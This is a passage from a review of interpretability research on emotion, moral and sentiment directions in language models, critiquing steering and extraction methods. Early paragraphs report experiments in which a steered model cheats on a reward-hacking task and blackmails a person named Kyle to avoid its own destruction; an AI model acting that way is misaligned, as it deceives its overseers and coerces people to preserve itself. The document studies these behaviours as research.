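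A simpler explanation for many steering results is that the added vector makes related words more likely and the model then continues from those words. Part of this is certainly true, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" vector directly favours words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". According to Choi and Weber, Sun and colleagues explain changes in refusal in a similar way. Words typical of refusals lie in the unpleasant, low-arousal part of the emotion space, so steering along the pleasantness and arousal axes changes how likely the model is to produce them.

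*AutoLexSteer* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible, because its vectors come from lists of associated words rather than examples of a behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, such a vector raised a refusal score from 0.46 to 1.66 and an honesty score from 0.39 to 1.54. A conventional difference-of-means vector raised them to only 1.36 and 1.24 and had more side effects on unrelated prompts. A change in behaviour alone therefore does not show that a vector represents more than a group of related words. But a model's activations for a word also encode its meaning, so a vector built from words may do more than insert those words.

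In the preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues added the vectors only at the words describing the activities, and the model answered just "A" or "B". The vectors therefore could not have put emotional words into the answer. They could still have changed the meaning of the descriptions, as an added adjective would, so the experiment rules out only the simplest version of the objection that steering works by inserting words.

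The reward-hacking task provides stronger evidence. In the transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues published, the model steered towards "desperate" reasoned in an even tone and cheated without visible emotion. When steered away from "calm", it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before deciding to cheat, so emotional wording could have contributed to that decision. It could also have contributed to the blackmail, where the model steered towards "desperate" wrote frantically about its imminent destruction before threatening Kyle.

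Researchers could separate the two routes by giving the frantic reasoning to an unsteered model and letting it finish the task. If it blackmailed Kyle as often as the steered model did, the words would be enough to explain the effect. Researchers could also keep the steering on and rewrite each step of the reasoning in neutral language before the model continues. If the blackmail persisted, the vector would have to influence the decision by some route other than the emotional words.

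## Repeating the measurements with other languages, media and methods

Nearly all the experiments so far used English text, and most of them found their directions with a single procedure. A concept could therefore look stable only because the language, medium and method stayed the same. Researchers have varied all three for emotions, but only the language and method for morality.

### Emotion directions in six languages

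Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, derived a reference direction for each emotion in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so that the versions differed mainly in emotion. They then computed directions for the same emotions from eight collections of human-written text. The English texts were Reddit comments, tweets and news headlines. The others were Spanish tweets, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian comments from YouTube and Facebook, and French texts for children.

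The table shows the average cosine between the directions from human texts and the reference directions, and how often a probe in the reference space identified a text's emotion.

| Model | Cosine, English | Cosine, other languages | Probe accuracy, English (%) | Probe accuracy, other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.84 | 0.84 | 47 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.93 | 0.94 | 40 | 45 |
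| OLMo 2, base | 0.88 | 0.83 | 42 | 45 |
| OLMo 2, tuned | 0.90 | 0.89 | 47 | 45 |
| Ministral | 0.94 | 0.93 | 39 | 45 |

The emotion directions carried over to other languages about as well as to other English texts. But a cosine of 0.84 is hard to judge without the cosine for mismatched emotions, such as German anger and the reference for joy. Jeong found that even unrelated neutral sentences produced activations with similar directions. If some of that shared component remains in the average for each emotion, it raises every cosine in the table. The probes were right less than half the time, so even closely matching directions don't reliably identify the emotion of a single text.

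Distances between texts carried over less well than directions in OLMo 2. Reichman and colleagues measured the mismatch as

$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(D_{ij}-D'_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}D_{ij}^2}$$

where D and D′ are the distances between the same pair of items in the two spaces. The result was 0.15 to 0.24 for Llama and Ministral, but about 0.6 for the OLMo 2 base model. Tuning lowered OLMo's stress, yet another measure showed severe distortion in about half of the tuned model's layers.

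The comparison also mixes language with genre, since all the German texts are old plays and all the Hindi texts are short stories. Only the tweets, in English and Spanish, allow a comparison of languages within one genre. Translations of the same texts would better separate the effects of language and genre.

Reichman and colleagues steered the models by training a small network for each emotion to shift the activations so that the model would name that emotion. Averaged over emotions, the models named the intended emotion for about 10 per cent of texts before steering and 79 to 91 per cent after. The average rise was more than 80 percentage points for the German plays but about 50 for the Hindi stories. The researchers attribute weaker results to languages and styles that are rare in the training data, though the plays suggest that an unfamiliar style alone does not weaken steering. Each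 network learned from examples to produce the emotion's name, so its success does not show that simply adding an English emotion vector would work in Hindi.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* offers a little evidence on that point. Strong steering with emotion vectors made Qwen 2.5 1.5B switch from English to Chinese, and some of the Chinese words suited the emotion, such as a word for "invade" produced by the "hostile" vector. But the output was breaking down at that strength, and the evidence covers only a few emotions in one model family. Qwen's training data contains a lot of Chinese, so a random vector of the same length might also have produced Chinese words.

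### Moral directions in other languages

Researchers have looked for moral directions in other languages, though mostly in older models. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) studied models that turn text into vectors but do not write replies. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I smile?" and took the first principal component of the resulting vectors as the moral direction. They correlated the verbs' positions along it with human ratings. The table shows the results for XLM-R, a multilingual model, with two ways of representing a sentence.

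| Sentence vectors | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| After extra training on sentence pairs | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The model seems to have no moral direction in any of the five languages when measured with the first method, but a strong one in all five with the second. The first method's figures could be low even if the model encoded moral information, because the first component captures whatever varies most between the sentences, which may not be moral content. The second method's figures are high partly because of the extra training, which taught the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The ratings are also a poor test of cultural differences, because the study that supplied them collected none specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. Hämmerl and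 colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on individual words and often handled negation incorrectly.

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) used methods closer to those in current work, computing difference-of-means directions for seven concepts, including commonsense morality, fairness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. The models were LLaMA2-chat, Qwen-chat and BLOOMZ, with between 560 million and 70 billion parameters. A direction was counted as correct on a pair of texts if it gave a higher score to the text on the positive side of the concept, so guessing would be right half the time. Even for the smallest model, average accuracy across the concepts exceeded 65 per cent in every language in its training data. For the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ, it exceeded 81 per cent in ten of the model's 12 languages.

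A model may have a working direction for a concept in each language, but these directions may differ. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, whose training data was overwhelmingly English, the English directions differed from those in other languages. The imbalance also affected transfer between languages with a lot of training data and languages with little, which worked mainly one way. Xu and colleagues used Google Translate to produce the non-English texts, so the test covers how models represent the same content in different languages, not how moral views differ between their speakers. Translation also preserves words that give away the concept, since a text about killing will contain a word for "kill" in any language.

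Models' moral answers also change with the language of the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that their judgments differed substantially between languages. The models generally did best in English, even when the correct answers came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language, but the moral principles in their reasoning did not shift to match the local culture. One explanation is that the models apply a shared moral representation less reliably outside English, but the study examined answers and training data rather than activations.

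The main belief studies, by Zhu, Bortoletto, Prakash and their colleagues, used English stories, and Kwon's messages about intent were also in English. These results don't show whether a direction for Noor's false belief would also work for a translation of the story.

### Emotions in pictures and in text

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* varies the medium instead of the language. It studies anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that process both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The researchers built separate emotion vectors from seven sources: three sets of stories written by different models, two collections of photographed faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), and two sets of generated images, one of portraits and one of scenes.

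Text and images pass through the same residual stream, so their vectors can be compared directly within a model. The cosine between the text and image vectors for the same emotion was only 0.15 to 0.31. That is well above the near-zero cosine of random directions in such a high-dimensional space, but the vectors for fear in a story and fear on a face still point in mostly different directions.

The researchers then fitted a rotation to five of the six emotions and used it to predict the image vector for the sixth from its text vector. For AffectNet and the generated images, the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors rose to between 0.29 and 0.53, and all 27 combinations of stories, images and model scored more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled emotions. For RAF-DB, the cosines were 0.08 to 0.21, and four of nine combinations exceeded that threshold. In RAF-DB,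 the vector for disgust is close to the one for happiness, and the vector for fear is close to the one for anger, unlike in most of the other sources.

The arrangement of the emotions therefore carries over from text to pictures to some extent, depending on the pictures. The test cannot show how closely the two arrangements match, because five pairs of vectors determine only a small part of a rotation in thousands of dimensions. The map can predict the sixth emotion's vector only as far as that vector resembles a mixture of the other five, which limits the score even if the arrangements match well. The 27 successes are also not independent, since they reuse the same models, stories and images.

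The arrangement of the emotions depended more on the source than on the model. The median correlation between tables of emotion similarities was 0.95 for two models given the same source and 0.66 for one model given two sources. Models may therefore agree in large part because researchers give them all the same material. As with the stories in van der Ben and colleagues' study, the source affected arousal more than valence.

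The study compares models using the harder test described at the start, in which the map is fitted without emotional images. Before mapping, emotion vectors from Ministral-3 had cosines near zero with those from Qwen3-VL. A map fitted on neutral faces raised the average cosine for AffectNet to 0.70, and one fitted on ordinary photographs raised it to 0.47. The two models therefore place emotions similarly relative to other visual content, as well as relative to other emotions.

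Emotion vectors from stories also changed how the models interpreted faces. Adding one at the positions that represent the image made the model much more likely to name that emotion, and vectors from stories worked about as well as vectors from images. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the result is not due to general disruption. In Qwen3-VL, adding emotion vectors changed the emotion the model named for 47 per cent of RAF-DB faces, but its answer about gender for only 2 per cent. These controls do not rule out the simpler explanation that both kinds of vector make the model more likely to say the emotion's name. The added vectors were also half as long as a typical activation, so even a small component shared by the two kinds could have been enough to change the answer.

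### Two ways to extract an emotion vector

The way researchers collect activations can matter as much as the material. In April 2026, Jeong published two comparisons of methods for small models. In comprehension-based extraction, the model reads prepared passages about people who feel an emotion. In generation-based extraction, the model writes stories about the emotion while the researcher records its activations.

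The first comparison, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found that generation produced more distinct emotion vectors than comprehension in all seven cases. In SmolLM2 1.7B, for example, the average cosine between emotions was 0.36 with generation and 0.67 with comprehension. But no pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine in any model, and the lowest cosine between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32. Jeong suggested that small models might lack the capacity to organise emotions by pleasantness.

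The choice of contrast text offers another explanation. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral stories, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all the emotions. Suppose that happy and sad stories differ from neutral ones by e + s and e − s, where e is what emotional stories have in common, s is pleasantness, and the two are at right angles. Then

$$\cos(\text{happy},\text{sad}) = \frac{\lVert e\rVert^2-\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2+\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

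If the squared length of e is twice that of s, the cosine is 0.33, close to the figure for SmolLM2. Subtracting the average of the two emotions removes e and changes the cosine to −1, but the model represents pleasantness equally well in both cases.

Jeong's second comparison used the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each row of the table below shows, for one model, how closely the emotion similarities from two different procedures agree.

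| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings within the writing method | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Method and number format together | 0.41 | 0.33 |

By comparison, Jeong's five main instruction-tuned models agreed with one another at 0.74 or more under a single procedure, although Gemma 3 1B agreed with them less closely. So two different models measured the same way can look much more similar than one model measured in two ways.

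The eight settings are details that a short description of the method might leave out:

- how many prompts the model receives
- how many stories it writes for each
- whether it chooses words at random or always takes the most likely one
- how long the stories are
- which token the researcher reads
- which layer the researcher reads
- whether the prompt uses the model's chat format
- which average the researcher subtracts

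Jeong changed all eight at once, so the result does not show which of them matter.

The near-zero agreement may also come mostly from noise. One set of settings used a single story per emotion. The other asked for ten stories from each of five prompts, but made the model always choose the most likely next token, so the ten stories from each prompt should be identical. That leaves five different stories at most. If two noisy measurements have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then

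$$\text{measured correlation} \approx \text{true correlation}\times\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

Two procedures with reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 would have a correlation of only 0.32 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Running each procedure twice with new stories would show how much of the disagreement between them is noise.

The comparison of number formats has a similar weakness. Rounding to 8 bits can change which word is most likely, and one different word may change the rest of the story, so the two formats may have produced different texts. Giving both versions the same finished stories would isolate the effect of rounding on the representation. The last row of the table gives another reason to doubt the comparison, since in Mistral changing both the method and the number format left more agreement than changing either alone. The 16-bit story vectors, which appear in the first three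 rows but not the last, may be unreliable.

Software did not cause the disagreement. Jeong extracted emotion vectors from Llama 3.2 3B with two common programming libraries, and the matching vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.999998.

Even a detailed description of a method can leave choices open. The original Claude paper did not specify how to apply its clean-up with neutral text across layers. Hollowell used the same neutral texts at every layer when repeating the study in Gemma, but another researcher could reasonably have chosen differently.

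### Two answers from the same moral sentences

The formula used to compute a direction can change the result even when the model and texts stay the same. Reblitz-Richardson computed the six moral directions in OLMo-2 1B both as probe weights and as differences of means. At the first layer, the mean cosine between the foundations' directions was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences of means. The gap may differ at other layers, because the probe directions at this layer did not meet the paper's standard for stability.

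The difference of means captures more of what all the moral foundations share, while the probe captures more of what is specific to each. The directions the two methods found for the same foundation had average cosines of 0.67 to 0.72, so they are related but far from interchangeable.

Probe weights and differences of means both support the conclusion that the moral foundations are distinct but related, and neither method reveals the groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. But the size of the component the foundations share depends on the method. Reblitz-Richardson's main evidence that this component is specific to morality is the contrast with non-moral concepts, whose mean cosine was 0.013. That figure comes from probe weights, and repeating the control with differences of means would show whether the contrast holds for both methods.

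A third method, which subtracts each neutral sentence from its moral counterpart and takes the first principal component of the differences, nearly failed. This component explained only 8 to 11 per cent of the variation in the differences, and its absolute cosines with the probe directions were just 0.07 to 0.26. The direction along which the differences vary most need not be the one they share, so a researcher who tried only this method might wrongly conclude that OLMo has no usable moral directions.

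### Emotion or sentiment

A direction can also be stable across methods and still track something simpler than its name suggests. For emotion vectors, the obvious candidate is sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, examined how emotion vectors relate to sentiment in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They built vectors for four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions from Reddit comments, then averaged each group and took the difference as a valence direction. They built a sentiment direction from film reviews and tweets by subtracting the average for negative texts from the average for positive ones.

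The valence and sentiment directions had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.23, which rose to between 0.55 and 0.72 after Khan and colleagues removed the main direction of variation in neutral text. That direction accounted for more than 99 per cent of that variation, so a single direction can dominate the activations in other model families as well as Gemma. It can also hide a relationship between two vectors. For example, (1, 1) and (−0.9, 1) have a cosine of about 0.05, but they point the same way once the first number is removed from each. Probes that predicted sentiment from the emotion vectors were about equally accurate with and without the main direction, because a probe can learn to compensate for a component that distorts the cosine.

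Khan and colleagues also removed the whole space spanned by the emotion vectors while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one, compared with less than one point when they removed a random space with the same number of dimensions. But the emotion space contains much more of the activation, so removing it changes the model's activation more. When they removed only enough of it to match the random space, the additional loss was 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. For film reviews it was 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

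The emotion vectors overlap heavily with sentiment, so these losses do not show that the models use anything specific to emotion. Another result suggests that the vectors do contain more than sentiment. On new comments, Khan and colleagues measured how often a vector ranked a comment with its own emotion above a comment with another. If the eight emotions were equally common, a perfect detector of sentiment alone would separate each emotion from the four of the opposite kind and guess among the other three:

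$$\tfrac{4}{7}\times 1+\tfrac{3}{7}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\approx 0.79$$

The cleaned vectors scored 0.88 in the smaller model and 0.89 in the larger, averaged over emotions and layers. Vocabulary may explain part of the excess, since people who express gratitude often write "thanks". A more direct test would be to remove the sentiment direction and check whether the vectors still distinguish fear from sadness, ideally with a lexical baseline for comparison.

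### Checks for a claim of consistency

Each of these failures suggests a check for anyone who claims that models represent a concept consistently:

1. Run the same procedure twice on one model with new texts, before comparing models or methods. Without this figure, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between Jeong's procedures is noise.
2. Change the source of the material within one model. In the vision-language models, this altered the arrangement of emotions more than changing the model did.
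3. When changing the language, keep the genre the same and collect judgments from people who speak the language. The German and Hindi emotion results mix language with genre, and the Arabic moral results rely on ratings that do not represent Arabic speakers.
4. Compute the direction in at least two ways, and repeat the controls for each. The similarity between OLMo's moral directions nearly doubled when the formula changed.
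5. Report the results with and without any clean-up, and with more than one contrast text. In Qwen, removing a single component turned almost unrelated directions into closely related ones.
6. Compare the concept with simpler ones that could produce the same result, and match the size of the interventions. Most of the apparent effect of removing Qwen's emotion space disappeared when the random removal was equally large.
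7. Add irrelevant words and test a lexical baseline. Ten random tokens were enough to lower the accuracy of belief probes, and word counts alone could match most emotions between two sets of stories.
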